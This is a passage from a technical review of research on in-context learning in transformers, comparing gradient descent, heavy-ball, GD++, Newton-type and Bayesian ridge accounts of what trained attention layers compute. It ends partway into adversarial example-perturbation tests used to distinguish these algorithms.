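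From this start, gradient flow first moves the weights nearly independently along each direction until each is close to its target. The small remaining errors add up over $d$ directions, so a second part of the proof shows that the loss keeps falling exponentially. Huang and colleagues also prove that errors do not build up when the network predicts each next iterate from its own slightly wrong outputs, even for inputs with a moderately different covariance. In a small experiment with ten dimensions and 20 examples, training from random weights with Adam produced the same pattern of weights as the construction.

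The result shows that one layer can do more over many passes than in one, and that training can reach the many-step solution. But the training targets specify each step of gradient descent, including the step size. Training on another algorithm's iterates would presumably teach the layer that algorithm instead, provided the layer could represent it.

### Moving beyond the teacher's algorithm

Cai and Cao (2026), in *Transformers with CoT Discover Heavy-Ball Acceleration Through Training*, ask what happens when the teacher is removed partway through. The heavy-ball method adds momentum to gradient descent, so that each step also continues part of the previous one:

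$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\alpha_t\nabla L(w_t)+\beta_t\,(w_t-w_{t-1})$$

Suppose the inputs have variances 0.5 and 1.5 in two directions and the true weights are (1, 1). Gradient descent from zero with step size 0.8 moves to (0.4, 1.2) and then to (0.64, 0.96). Heavy-ball can take the same first step and then reach (1, 1) exactly on the second, with $\alpha_1=5/3$ and $\beta_1=1/4$.

Cai and Cao use the same task with one linear attention layer, and add a code to each generated token that marks its step. They first train the network with gradient descent iterates as targets, then have it work from its own outputs with the true $w$ as the target at every step. Both stages provably converge under gradient flow. Cai and Cao also prove that, in the second half of the generated sequence, output $t+1$ is close to iterate $t$ of heavy-ball with the best possible coefficients, even though no heavy-ball iterate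 was used as a target.

The proof also explains why minimizing the loss leads to this method. Everything the layer can generate has the form $p(S)\,w$, where $p$ is a polynomial with no constant term and degree at most the number of steps taken. Among these polynomials, the heavy-ball iterate has the lowest expected error at each step. The layer lags by one step because it cannot choose the highest coefficient freely at every step. Fixed coefficients work for every prompt because, in high dimensions, the spread of variances is nearly the same across prompts.

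The guarantee is loose at realistic sizes because it requires $n$ and $d$ to be at least of the order of $\exp(\log^4(1/\epsilon))$, where $\epsilon$ is the permitted relative error. For an error of 10%, this is more than a trillion, up to a constant factor. In the experiments, which used 16 dimensions, 32 examples and random initial weights, the trained network still closely matched a well-tuned heavy-ball method.

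In the experiments, the network performed about as well as gradient descent without the position codes. Without the teacher, training from random weights was unstable in every configuration tested, and lower learning rates only delayed the failure. A gentler schedule might prevent the instability, but the theorem does not cover training without the teacher. The later stage also supplies the hidden weight vector as a target at every step, which ordinary next-token prediction does not do. Cai and Cao compare the two stages to pretraining and reinforcement learning, but only as motivation.

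### Softmax attention on regression

A softmax head outputs a weighted average, so on its own it cannot subtract one label from another. He, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*, find that training solves this problem by pairing heads. They train one softmax layer on noisy few-shot regression with 40 examples in five dimensions, starting from ordinary random weights and scoring only the query's label. With any number of heads, the trained layer comes to have this form:

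$$\hat y_\star=\sum_h\mu_h\sum_{i=1}^n y_i\,\frac{\exp(\omega_h\,x_i\cdot x_\star)}{\sum_l\exp(\omega_h\,x_l\cdot x_\star)}$$

Only two numbers per head matter. With two heads, $\omega$ is about 0.13 in one and −0.13 in the other, while $\mu$ is about 3.5 and −3.5. When $\omega$ is small, the softmax weight is approximately $\frac1n\big(1+\omega(x_i-\bar x)\cdot x_\star\big)$, where $\bar x$ is the average input. Subtracting the negative head from the positive one cancels the constant part and leaves

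$$\hat y_\star\approx\frac{2\mu\omega}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n y_i\,(x_i-\bar x)\cdot x_\star$$

This is one gradient step from zero with centred inputs, which He and colleagues call debiased gradient descent. Its step size is about 0.91, and the best value for a centred step in this setting is 0.88.

In the earlier example with labels 2 and 4, a single softmax head predicted about 2.1 for the query −3 instead of −6. Two heads with $\omega=\pm0.1$ and $\mu=\pm20$ predict −5.96 for that query and 5.96 for the query 3.

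In a one-head layer, $\omega$ instead settles at about 0.52, and the layer predicts a rescaled average of the labels in which similar inputs count for more. This method is called kernel regression. According to He and colleagues, Siyu Chen and colleagues proved in 2024 that a softmax layer converges to this kind of predictor from a specialized starting point. With 40 examples, the two-head layer is more accurate than the one-head layer. Using more than two heads brings no further gain, because each extra head joins the positive or negative group or drops to zero.

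All the softmax layers also improved on prompts longer than those in training. For the theory, He and colleagues analyse training with an approximation of the exact loss, so the evidence that the full set of weights reaches this pattern from a random start is experimental.

### Softmax attention on classification

Language models predict discrete tokens, so their task is closer to classification than to regression. *Softmax > Linear* (Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh, 2025) studies a classification task in which each prompt has its own randomly drawn classes and its points lie on a sphere. The network receives labelled points and has to classify one more.

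The first construction uses weights that perform a gradient step on the usual cross-entropy loss. A linear classifier with zero weights gives all classes the same probability, so the error on each example is its label minus a constant. The constant has no effect on the final probabilities, which leaves the familiar sum of labels weighted by dot products. With softmax attention, the weights on the labels become proportional to $\exp(x_i\cdot x_\star/\sigma^2)$. For points on a unit sphere, this is a constant times the Gaussian kernel, a similarity score that falls off with distance. The layer then performs a gradient step in the space of functions built from this kernel. The softmax denominator changes the step size according to how many examples lie near the query.

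In the experiments, which scored only the query's class, trained linear layers closely matched one step of gradient descent. Trained softmax layers mostly matched the kernel version, with kernel width and step size fitted by search. The main text contains no proofs about training. The output can also be described more plainly as a weighted vote among neighbours, because the score for each class is a constant times the share of attention that goes to examples of that class. Some trained layers did the reverse, attending to the most distant examples and ruling out their classes.

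A convergence theorem does exist for a related task with two classes. Zhang and Cao (2026), in *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent*, use the exponential loss

$$L(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n e^{-\theta\cdot z_i},\qquad z_i=y_ix_i$$

where the labels $y_i$ are 1 or −1. Dividing the gradient by the loss gives

$$-\frac{\nabla L(\theta)}{L(\theta)}=\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{e^{-\theta\cdot z_i}}{\sum_l e^{-\theta\cdot z_l}}\,z_i$$

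The right-hand side is a softmax average of the examples with scores $-\theta\cdot z_i$. A softmax head therefore computes a step of normalized gradient descent exactly, and stacked layers compute successive steps. Normalization keeps the step from becoming tiny once the fit is good. With $z$ equal to 1 and 3 and $\theta=10$, the plain gradient has size about 0.00002, while the normalized step is still about 1.

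To train one layer, Zhang and Cao give it a random starting classifier and use a single step of plain gradient descent as the target. All weights start at zero. A softmax layer with zero weights still averages its inputs, so its value weights receive a gradient, whereas linear attention would receive none. Because of symmetry, two numbers describe the whole training process. Training with ordinary gradient descent in small finite steps brings them to values at which the layer performs normalized gradient descent on slightly rescaled inputs. Applying the layer repeatedly, which is done only after training, gives a classifier whose error shrinks with more passes and more examples.

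The softmax provides a simpler explanation for the difference between teacher and student than Zhang and Cao's, which is that transformers may discover algorithms of their own. Softmax weights always add up to one, so the layer cannot omit the normalization. The normalization hardly matters during training, because the starting classifiers all have length 1 and the loss is close to $e^{\sigma^2/2}$ in every long prompt, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the inputs. The trained layer multiplies its output by almost exactly this factor, which makes its step nearly equal to the teacher's. The two algorithms diverge only when the layer runs repeatedly and the loss falls.

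### Taught and emergent procedures

The results differ in what training supplied and in how much they establish about it.

| Setting | Training targets | Starting weights | What the result covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looped linear attention | Query's label | Every pass is already a preconditioned gradient step | Optimum, and convergence to a small loss |
| Linear attention with written steps | Gradient descent iterates, then the true weights | Only the blocks the construction needs are nonzero | Convergence |
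| The same with position codes | Gradient descent iterates, then the true weights at every step | Two nonzero numbers, one block frozen at zero | Convergence in both stages, to nearly heavy-ball |
| Multi-head softmax, regression | Query's label | Random | Experiments, with theory for an approximate loss |
| Softmax, many classes | Query's class | No theorem about training | Constructions and experiments |
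| Softmax, two classes | One plain gradient step | All zero | Convergence to one normalized step |

When the training targets come from gradient descent, convergence shows that a network can learn the procedure when trained to imitate it, but not that next-token prediction alone would produce it. A language model could learn some procedures by imitating worked calculations in text, but few documents list the successive weights of a regression.

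Training on answers alone is better evidence for an emergent optimizer, provided that the network could have learned something else. The looped theorem is weak in this respect because, with $u$ at zero, the restricted weights allow only preconditioned gradient steps. The two-head softmax layer could have reproduced the one-head solution by switching off a head, but training from random weights led to a gradient step, which predicts better. This is the clearest case in the table of gradient descent emerging without a teacher, although it involves only one step, on data for which a linear model is correct.

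None of these papers proves that next-token training turns a standard deep transformer, with softmax attention and separate weights in each layer, into an in-context optimizer. Gatmiry and colleagues leave open the cases of separate weights in each layer and nonlinear attention. Cai and Cao leave softmax attention and practical optimizers such as AdamW to future work, and Dragutinović and colleagues list multilayer networks and the role of the perceptrons among the remaining challenges. Part of the difficulty is that most of the convergence proofs use the symmetry of Gaussian data to keep nearly all the weights at zero, which leaves only a few numbers or small matrices to track. Natural text lacks this symmetry, and in a deep network each layer's gradient depends on what all the other layers compute.

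## What do small trained transformers compute when researchers look inside?

Experiments can test networks that the convergence proofs do not cover. Between 2022 and 2024, von Oswald and colleagues trained small transformers from random weights and compared the trained networks with their own constructions. Their regression paper uses few-shot prompts, and *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* uses next-element prediction. The largest network has twelve layers, and nearly all the data is synthetic.

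### One layer on regression prompts

In the basic test, von Oswald and colleagues trained one linear attention layer on prompts with ten examples, ten-dimensional inputs and noiseless labels. Each input coordinate was drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. They used Adam with 2,048 new prompts per step and repeated the training with five random seeds. For comparison, they tuned the hand-built layer's step size to minimize its loss over 10,000 tasks.

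The two layers reached the same loss. This is weak evidence that they use the same procedure, because even the best gradient step leaves about half the error of always predicting zero, and a different procedure could have the same average error. So the researchers also compared the layers' individual predictions on another 10,000 tasks, and the derivative of each prediction with respect to the query. A layer's prediction is linear in the query, so this derivative is the weight vector of the model that the layer has implicitly fitted to the prompt. The two layers' derivatives pointed in almost the same direction, and the distance between them was close to zero.

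The strongest comparison is between the trained and hand-built weights. Averaging the weights of two networks that solve a task in different ways usually produces a network that fails. But after the researchers corrected for scale, the average of the trained and hand-built matrices had the same loss as either one.

The agreement also held outside the training conditions. The two losses rose together when the researchers enlarged the inputs or the true weights, or drew the inputs from normal, exponential or Laplace distributions. When they applied each layer repeatedly, both losses quickly grew without bound. When they scaled every update down to 75% of its size, both losses fell steadily over 50 repetitions.

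This match is close to exact, but the optimality theorems show that a linear attention layer has few other options on data this symmetric. The experiment is more informative about convergence, since it shows that Adam can reach the gradient step from small random weights, a case that the theorem by Zhang, Frei and Bartlett does not cover. With some seeds the loss barely moved for a long time and then dropped suddenly, while layers with two heads converged quickly every time. The layer did not align with gradient descent when it trained repeatedly on a very small fixed set of tasks, but it aligned nearly perfectly with more than 2,048 tasks.

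The match with gradient descent was worse when layers used components closer to those of a standard transformer. A softmax layer with one head could not reach the loss of a gradient step, but adding a second head removed most of the difference. In the trained two-head layer, the off-diagonal entries of the two key-query matrices nearly cancelled when summed, leaving the diagonal matrix that the construction requires. This was an early sign of the pairing of heads that He and colleagues later analysed. Layer normalization, which rescales each vector to a standard size, also raised the loss, probably because it discards information about the magnitude of inputs and labels.

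### Several layers and GD++

Next, von Oswald and colleagues trained a linear attention layer that runs twice with the same weights. Early in training its predictions resembled two steps of plain gradient descent, but by the end it was more accurate. The trained layer also changes the inputs at every pass:

$$x_j\leftarrow x_j-\gamma\,XX^\top x_j$$

The columns of $X$ are the inputs in the prompt, and $\gamma$ is a number fixed in the weights. Von Oswald and colleagues use the name GD++ for a gradient step combined with this change. One head can perform both at once, since each is a sum over examples weighted by the same dot products.

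Changing the inputs evens out how much they vary in different directions, so a single step size works better for all of them. If $\lambda$ is the sum of squared inputs along one of the main directions of variation, the change turns it into

$$\lambda\,(1-\gamma\lambda)^2$$

For prompts of 25 examples, the trained value of $\gamma$ was 0.099. This reduces $\lambda$ from 5 to about 1.28 in one direction but only from 0.5 to 0.45 in another, so the ratio between them falls from 10 to less than 3. The trained values ranged from 0.179 for 10 examples to 0.029 for 100, and they were close to the values that minimize this ratio across tasks.

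This correction depends on the prompt's inputs, unlike the preconditioner in the one-layer theorems, which is the same for every prompt. The correction therefore moves the network towards least squares, and von Oswald and colleagues note that it resembles the first terms of a series for the inverse of $XX^\top$. The looped-transformer theorem by Gatmiry and colleagues does not cover this correction, because it restricts the weights so that the inputs stay the same from one pass to the next.

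For the two-pass network, GD++ matched the predictions almost perfectly, and averaging the weights again worked. For a network of five layers with separate weights, the researchers had to tune ten numbers, a step size and a $\gamma$ for each layer. They chose these to reduce the regression loss rather than to imitate the transformer, which makes the close match in predictions more convincing. But the match was weaker on inputs far from the training range, and averaging the weights now raised the loss except with some seeds. Von Oswald and colleagues attribute the higher loss to scale factors that can move between layers without changing the output. That may be right, but without a better correction for these factors, comparing weights can't confirm that the deeper network follows GD++ layer by layer. A network of twelve layers with four heads and multilayer perceptrons also behaved much like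 twelve steps of GD++.

### Fitting sine waves

A gradient step on a linear model can fit a curve if earlier computation supplies suitable features. For example,

$$a\sin(x+\rho)=(a\cos\rho)\sin x+(a\sin\rho)\cos x$$

so a sine wave of any height $a$ and phase $\rho$ is a linear function of the two features $\sin x$ and $\cos x$. Von Oswald and colleagues tested this with prompts of ten points from a random sine wave. Their network mapped each point to 40 dimensions, transformed it with a multilayer perceptron, and then applied one linear attention layer.

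In the control network, the researchers fixed the attention layer at the gradient-descent construction and trained only the earlier parts, starting from the same random weights. The two networks had similar accuracy, and their curves nearly matched both before and after the attention layer. So training the attention layer freely brought little benefit over a gradient step on learned features. However, as in the linear task, a single linear attention layer has few other ways to use the examples.

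### Three kinds of sequence

In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald and colleagues turned to autoregressive training. They generated each sequence from a hidden state $h_t$:

$$h_{t+1}=W f(h_t)+\text{noise},\qquad s_t=C h_t+\text{noise}$$

The network receives the observations $s_t$ and has to predict the next one. The matrix $W$ is a random rotation, possibly with a reflection, and changes with every sequence.

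| Task | What the network receives | What it needs before it can fit a linear model |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, fully observed | The whole state, in 10 dimensions | Pairs of consecutive observations |
| Linear, partially observed | 5 measurements of a 15-dimensional state | Several past observations combined into one vector |
| Nonlinear | The whole state, which passes through a neural network $f$ before $W$ acts | The features that $f$ computes, then pairs |

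A point moving around a circle shows why partial observation requires a longer memory. Suppose the point turns by 60 degrees per step and only its horizontal position is visible. The observations are 1, 0.5, −0.5, −1, −0.5, 0.5, 1 and so on. The value after 0.5 is −0.5 on the way down but 1 on the way up, so the latest observation is not enough to predict the next one. The last two observations are enough, and the rule is linear, since each value equals the previous one minus the one before that. If each observation contains 5 measurements of a 15-dimensional state and there is no noise, three consecutive observations are generally enough.

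The main network for these tasks has seven softmax attention layers with four heads each, plus multilayer perceptrons and layer normalization. In most experiments the sequences have 50 elements, and each token contains a single observation. The construction requires tokens that also contain the previous observation, so the network has to build those tokens itself.

### Pairing tokens in the first layer

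Von Oswald and colleagues had already seen signs of this in the regression paper, where they put inputs and labels in separate tokens and trained a two-layer network. Just before the loss fell, the first layer's output at each position became sensitive to the next token, as if the layer were copying each label to its input. The final loss matched one gradient step rather than two, so the first layer seems to have been used for copying instead of a gradient step. Training took about ten times as long as when each token already contained an input and its label, and it succeeded only with a softmax in the first layer.

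The autoregressive networks cannot attend to later tokens, so they pair each token with its predecessor. Von Oswald and colleagues examined this with linear probes, which are linear maps fitted to a network's activations to test whether a quantity can be read from them. A probe on the first layer's output at position 50 could recover observation 49 almost perfectly, but the error rose quickly for earlier observations. Consistent with this, the attention weights, averaged over 2,048 sequences, fell almost entirely on the current and previous positions, whatever the tokens contained.

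In the partially observed task, the first layer kept more of the past, and probes could recover the four previous observations with little error. In the nonlinear task, probes on early layers increasingly recovered the features computed by $f$, and then pairs of those features. The theory predicted all three patterns. The attention weights show the copying directly, so the evidence for this stage is strong. But many procedures could use the resulting pairs, including some that don't fit a model.

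### Linear networks with one and six layers

To study what happens after the pairing, von Oswald and colleagues gave ready-made pairs to networks of linear attention layers. A single trained layer matched the gradient step of their Proposition 1 almost exactly, in both its loss at every context length and the visible pattern of its weights. To get the closest fit, they had to adjust both the step size and the initial inner model $\Phi_0$. They found the same result for sequences that shrink over time.

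They also ran a control in which every sequence had the same $W$. The trained layer then predicted much better than a gradient step, and its weights no longer had the clear structure of the construction. Deeper networks showed little sign of the expected intermediate quantities. The networks had apparently stored $W$ in their weights, so they did not need to infer it from the context. Next-element prediction therefore produced a gradient step only when $W$ changed between sequences.

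The weights of the trained six-layer network followed a simple pattern that was harder to interpret. In each head, the two matrix products that determine the output together contain 3,200 numbers. Most of their structure lay on the diagonals of smaller blocks, so von Oswald and colleagues replaced each of these diagonals with its average and set the other entries to zero. The resulting formula, which they call CompressedAlg, has 16 parameters per head and reached almost the same loss as the trained network. So did a network with weights halfway between the two.

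The symmetry of the data might explain much of this compression, because it favours blocks that are multiples of the identity, as in the one-layer regression theorems. A network running another algorithm with the same symmetry would therefore compress in the same way. Von Oswald and colleagues call the formula "convoluted" and say it is hard to connect exactly to Proposition 2, their multi-layer construction.

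### What the probes find in deeper networks

The compressed formula did not settle the question, so von Oswald and colleagues probed the six-layer network for the next observation $s_{t+1}$, which the network has to predict, and the preconditioned input $H_t^{-1}s_t$, which the early layers in Proposition 2 approximate. They fitted a separate probe for each layer and position. The probes recovered both quantities more accurately in later layers and with longer contexts, and the same happened in the seven-layer softmax networks on all three tasks.

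Decoding the next observation with a probe is weak evidence for any particular algorithm, because this should work on every network that builds up a good prediction over several layers. Decoding the preconditioned input is more specific evidence, because several methods of solving least squares would use that quantity, while it has no obvious role in a network that only looks for similar past observations. However, a probe does not show whether later layers use the information it decodes, and none of the experiments altered the preconditioned input inside the network to see whether the prediction changed.

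Together, the two results do not quite fit Proposition 2. Only the last layer takes a gradient step in that construction, so the next observation should become readable abruptly at the end, but in the trained networks it became readable gradually. Von Oswald and colleagues conclude that training found a hybrid that lowers the inner loss from layer to layer while also improving the preconditioning. This resembles GD++, where each layer changes both the inputs and the errors.

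They also compared prediction errors and found that, at every context length, the six-layer linear network had almost the same error as six steps of Proposition 2. Softmax networks with three and seven layers matched three and seven steps. For the partially observed and nonlinear tasks, the errors matched once the procedure received suitable features, either stacked observations or the output of the true $f$. The researchers chose the procedure's settings for the lowest error rather than the best match, so flexible fitting alone does not explain the agreement. But these are average errors, and two methods that both approach least squares can have similar averages while disagreeing on individual sequences. The regression experiments ruled this out by comparing predictions.

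### Replacing softmax layers with linear ones

The constructions use linear attention, so they apply to softmax networks only if the softmax has little effect. This can happen when attention scores are small, as in the two-head regression layers that He and colleagues studied.

Von Oswald and colleagues tested this by training a linear attention layer to imitate one softmax layer of a trained network, then swapping it in for that layer. They repeated the test for each layer and for inputs of 4 to 60 dimensions, with the context length set to four times the dimension. When the inputs had enough dimensions, replacing any layer after the first hardly changed the loss. The first layer could not be replaced this way. This fits its role in copying, because copying from one exact position needs sharply concentrated attention.

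This is good evidence that the later layers are not searching for a single best match, because that would also require sharp attention. But the experiment replaced only one layer at a time, and the errors might add up if all the layers were made linear. A linear layer can also do things other than gradient descent, as the compressed formula shows, so the evidence is much less direct for deep networks than for one layer. In 2025, Cole and colleagues still listed which algorithm transformers learn on dynamical systems as a research question, and did not study it themselves.

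### Induction heads

Interpretability researchers had already found token pairing in language models, as part of a different mechanism. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a circuit of two attention heads in different layers. The first head copies information about each token to the position after it. The second, called the induction head, attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that it will come next. If a text has mentioned "Marta Novak" and "Marta" appears again, the circuit makes "Novak" more likely.

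Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. Induction heads formed at the same time as in-context learning sharply improved, and changes to the architecture that shifted one also shifted the other. In small models, removing the heads greatly reduced in-context learning. They proposed that these heads might account for most in-context learning in large models too, but described their evidence for this as correlational.

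According to von Oswald and colleagues, the pairing in their networks is the same as the first stage of this circuit. They interpret it as building a training set for the inner model. The second stage is where the accounts differ. For vectors, they write the induction head's prediction as

$$\hat s_{t+1}=\sum_{t'<t}s_{t'+1}\,\frac{\exp(\beta\,s_{t'}\cdot s_t)}{\sum_{l<t}\exp(\beta\,s_l\cdot s_t)}$$

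When $\beta$ is large, nearly all the weight goes to the past observation with the highest dot product. In the earlier sequence 1, 2, 4, the best match for 4 is 2, so the induction head predicts the element that followed 2, which is 4. Least squares fits the doubling rule and predicts 8.

The regression paper had suggested that induction heads could be a special case of gradient descent in context. The later paper places the two at opposite extremes, because an induction head requires a sharp softmax while the optimizer requires an almost linear one. It also reports that when the number of dimensions and the context length grow in proportion, the error of the induction-style method rises, while the error of least squares barely changes. This difference would favor least squares during training on these tasks, where a linear rule generates the data. In text, exact repetition is common and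 the next token seldom follows from a linear rule, so copying may be the better strategy.

A transformer can also combine both abilities. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) trains transformers on sequences that switch between several linear systems, each marked by a symbol. When a symbol returns, the transformer has to recall the matching system and continue its sequence from where it stopped. Pruning experiments and tests on unfamiliar data suggest that at least two mechanisms are involved, one of which largely ignores the symbols and predicts from the previous token and the context. The transformers learned to continue a resumed sequence much earlier in training than they learned to recall it from its symbol.

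Later work also weakened the case for induction heads as the main mechanism of few-shot learning. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Function-vector heads produce outputs that encode the task and can make a model perform it without examples. The two groups overlap little, but heads that score high on one measure tend to score fairly high on the other. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads reduced few-shot accuracy about as much as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads reduced accuracy much more.

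Part of the disagreement comes from how in-context learning is measured. Olsson and colleagues measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, and by that measure induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in most of the larger models. Yin and Steinhardt found that many function-vector heads begin as induction heads during training. So even if token pairing appears in a language model just as in-context learning improves, the model may later rely on something else.

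### Why errors can rise with the first examples

Von Oswald and colleagues gave their sequence-trained networks few-shot regression prompts of the form $x_1,y_1,x_2,y_2,\dots$, without changing any weights. The error rose at first, a side effect of token pairing, but eventually fell as examples accumulated, so the networks had acquired some few-shot ability from next-element prediction alone.

They attribute this to the network pairing every two neighbours, so that it also treats each label and the unrelated input after it as an example. Suppose the label always equals the input and the prompt is 1, 1, 4. The inner model is then fitted to the true pair (1, 1) and the false pair (1, 4). Least squares gives a slope of 2.5, so the model predicts 10 instead of 4, a larger error than if it had predicted zero.

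With more examples, the false pairs largely cancel because they point in unrelated directions, but their inputs still enlarge the matrix that least squares inverts. The inputs and labels in this experiment have the same variance, so half of that matrix comes from false pairs and the fitted model approaches $W/2$ rather than $W$. The predictions would then level off at half the correct values.

Two tests support this explanation. Ordinary least squares on the same overlapping pairs produced a similar curve, including the early rise. The researchers also inserted a separator token between examples and trained only that token, which improved the predictions considerably. Another 20 trained tokens at the start of the prompt helped with the first few examples. The separator result is less specific evidence than the least-squares result, because a trained token could help in ways other than breaking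 up false pairs.

Large language models sometimes show a similar rise, which Lin and Lee (2024), in *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning*, call "early ascent". Their explanation, which does not involve token pairing, is that a few examples can lead a model to retrieve the wrong skill from pretraining, and further examples then correct the mistake. *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (2024) reproduces the effect in another synthetic task and attributes it to competition between algorithms. Von Oswald and colleagues present false pairs as only one cause, and false pairs and wrong retrieval could both occur in the same model. A separator between examples would help with false pairs but would not obviously help a model that has retrieved the wrong skill.

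## Which other procedures explain the same behaviour, and what decides between them?

On Gaussian regression, many algorithms make nearly the same predictions. With 40 noiseless examples in 20 dimensions, least squares recovers the true weights exactly. Ridge regression with a very small penalty comes close, and so do gradient descent and Newton's method if run for long enough. An accurate deep network could be using any of them. Comparing network weights identified the algorithm for one linear attention layer but not for five, so the evidence on deeper networks has to come from conditions under which the algorithms make different predictions.

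Least squares was an early candidate. In 2022, Shivam Garg and colleagues trained networks with the GPT-2 architecture on this task. Garg's group and Akyürek's both argued that such networks implement ordinary least squares, according to *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues, 2024). But least squares only specifies which weights to choose, and a network could find those weights in several ways.

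A transformer might learn in context without iterating. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) constructs a transformer that uses layer normalization to output the least-squares estimate directly. In some small networks trained with a penalty on large weights, this mechanism accounted for most of the fit, and another mechanism improved it. But the training target was the least-squares estimate itself, so the experiment doesn't show that training on ordinary labels would lead to the same solution.

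### How quickly the error falls with depth

Gradient descent and Newton's method approach the least-squares solution at very different speeds. Consider one direction in which the inputs vary, and let $\lambda$ be the sum of their squares along it. A gradient step of size $\eta$ multiplies the remaining error by $1-\eta\lambda$, while a Newton iteration squares the fraction that remains. If both start from the same first step, the fractions left are

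$$\text{gradient descent: }(1-\eta\lambda)^k,\qquad\text{Newton: }(1-\eta\lambda)^{2^k}$$

after $k$ gradient steps or $k$ Newton iterations. With $1-\eta\lambda=0.9$, seven gradient steps leave 48% of the error, but seven Newton iterations leave about 0.0001%. Gradient descent needs 128 steps to get that far.

The formula also shows that, from this start, Newton's $k$-th estimate is exactly the one that gradient descent reaches after $2^k$ steps. Researchers therefore can't distinguish the two methods from a single set of predictions. But the methods need different numbers of rounds, which researchers can compare with the number of layers in a network.

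Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, made this comparison on a 12-layer softmax network trained on up to 40 examples in 20 dimensions. They fitted a new linear readout to each layer to get its predictions, then found the number of gradient steps or Newton iterations whose errors were most similar. Between layers 3 and 9, each layer advanced by about three Newton iterations. The number of gradient steps needed to match these layers grew exponentially with depth, and some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of steps. The last few layers added little because the predictions were already close to least squares.

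They also trained on inputs with a variance of 100 in half of the directions and 1 in the other half. The directions were random for each prompt, so no preconditioner stored in the weights could suit every prompt. Gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps. The network was still about as accurate as 21 Newton iterations, the same number as for isotropic inputs.

This is strong evidence against plain gradient descent with one step per layer. The evidence for Newton's method is weaker, as Fu and colleagues acknowledge. BFGS, which estimates curvature from successive gradients, showed the same linear match with depth, so they claim only that the network approximates some second-order method (one that uses curvature). Their hand-built network performs one Newton iteration per layer, while each trained layer advanced by about three, so training did not simply find that construction.

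The result is also compatible with GD++, the variant that von Oswald and colleagues found in their deeper linear networks. *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* (Vladymyrov, Sandler and colleagues, 2024) proves that GD++ with suitable settings converges at the same kind of rate as Newton's method. Once its layers have made the variances of the inputs nearly equal, one gradient step removes almost all the remaining error. Fu and colleagues cite this proof in support of their own claim. The disagreement is therefore partly about terminology, since GD++ is both a gradient method and a second-order one.

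### Adapting to an unknown noise level

Vladymyrov and colleagues also tested linear attention networks on a problem that GD++ handles badly, in which each prompt had its own noise level that was not given to the network. If the noise variance $\sigma^2$ is known, the best method is ridge regression with penalty $\sigma^2$. For $n$ isotropic examples, this multiplies the least-squares weights by roughly $n/(n+\sigma^2)$. With 20 examples, the factor is 0.95 for a noise variance of 1 and 0.44 for a variance of 25, so a good predictor has to estimate the noise from the prompt.

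When the weight matrices are diagonal, four numbers describe each layer. GD++ uses two of them, one for changing the inputs and one for the gradient step. A third multiplies every label by

$$1+\omega\sum_i y_i^2$$

If $\omega$ is negative, this shrinks the predictions more when the labels are large, as they tend to be in noisy prompts. The fourth mixes labels into the inputs. In a simplified two-layer case, this makes the next gradient step smaller when the linear fit leaves larger errors.

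The networks had one to seven layers and trained on 20 examples in ten dimensions. Those restricted to GD++ did about as well as ridge regression with a single fixed penalty. With all four numbers free and a wide noise range, four-layer networks beat a method that estimates the noise from the least-squares errors and then applies ridge regression. Networks with five or more layers matched or beat a version of that method with two extra tuned settings. Training produced a procedure that still contains gradient steps but matches no textbook algorithm.

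One part of the paper's account follows from the architecture alone. Vladymyrov and colleagues prove that, in any linear attention network on such prompts, the label slot at every layer contains a multiple of the label minus a linear function of the input. Finding a linear model inside such a network is therefore no evidence about what training did, but how that model changes from layer to layer is informative.

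### Ridge regression as Bayesian prediction

Another account describes the network by what it predicts, without specifying any steps. The prediction with the lowest expected squared error is the average of the possible answers, weighted by their probability given the prompt. Suppose the components of $w$ are independent standard Gaussians and the noise has variance $\sigma^2$. Bayes' rule gives

$$p(w\mid\text{prompt})\propto\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\Big[\sum_i(y_i-w\cdot x_i)^2+\sigma^2\|w\|^2\Big]\Big)$$

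The bracket is the ridge regression loss with penalty $\sigma^2$. The distribution is Gaussian, so its mean is at its peak, where the bracket is smallest. In the earlier example with inputs 1 and 2 and labels 3 and 6, a noise variance of 1 changes the estimated slope from 3 to $15/(5+1)=2.5$.

Any network that reaches the lowest possible loss on such data must therefore predict like ridge regression, whatever happens inside it. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, cite earlier work showing that transformers learn ridge regression with the best penalty when every prompt has a new task. Matrix inversion, Newton's method and gradient descent on the ridge loss can all produce these predictions, so a network can both be Bayesian and run an optimizer.

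The Bayesian account makes distinct predictions when the distribution of tasks changes. *Transformers can optimally learn regression mixture models* (2023) trained 12-layer networks on prompts whose labels came from a mixture of 5 or 20 linear models. The networks predicted much better than least squares, which doesn't use the fact that only a few models are possible. Gradient descent on the prompt's squared error converges to least squares, so it can't explain this advantage on its own. Raventós and colleagues also found that networks trained on tasks from a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian, came to match the best predictor for that distribution.

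### Attacks built for a particular algorithm

Anwar and colleagues compared algorithms using attacks that alter a few examples in the prompt to make a model output a chosen wrong answer for the query. If two models compute the same function, an attack designed for one should also work on the other.

For a single gradient step, the attacker can calculate the change, because each example adds a separate term to the prediction. In the earlier worked context, the inputs were 1 and 2, the labels 2 and 4, the query 3 and the step size 0.4, and the layer correctly predicted 6. Changing the second input to 4.5 forces the prediction to

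$$0.2\,(2\cdot1\cdot3+4\cdot4.5\cdot3)=12$$

Least squares on the altered examples gives a slope of about 0.94 and predicts 2.8, which is also wrong but far from the attacker's target.

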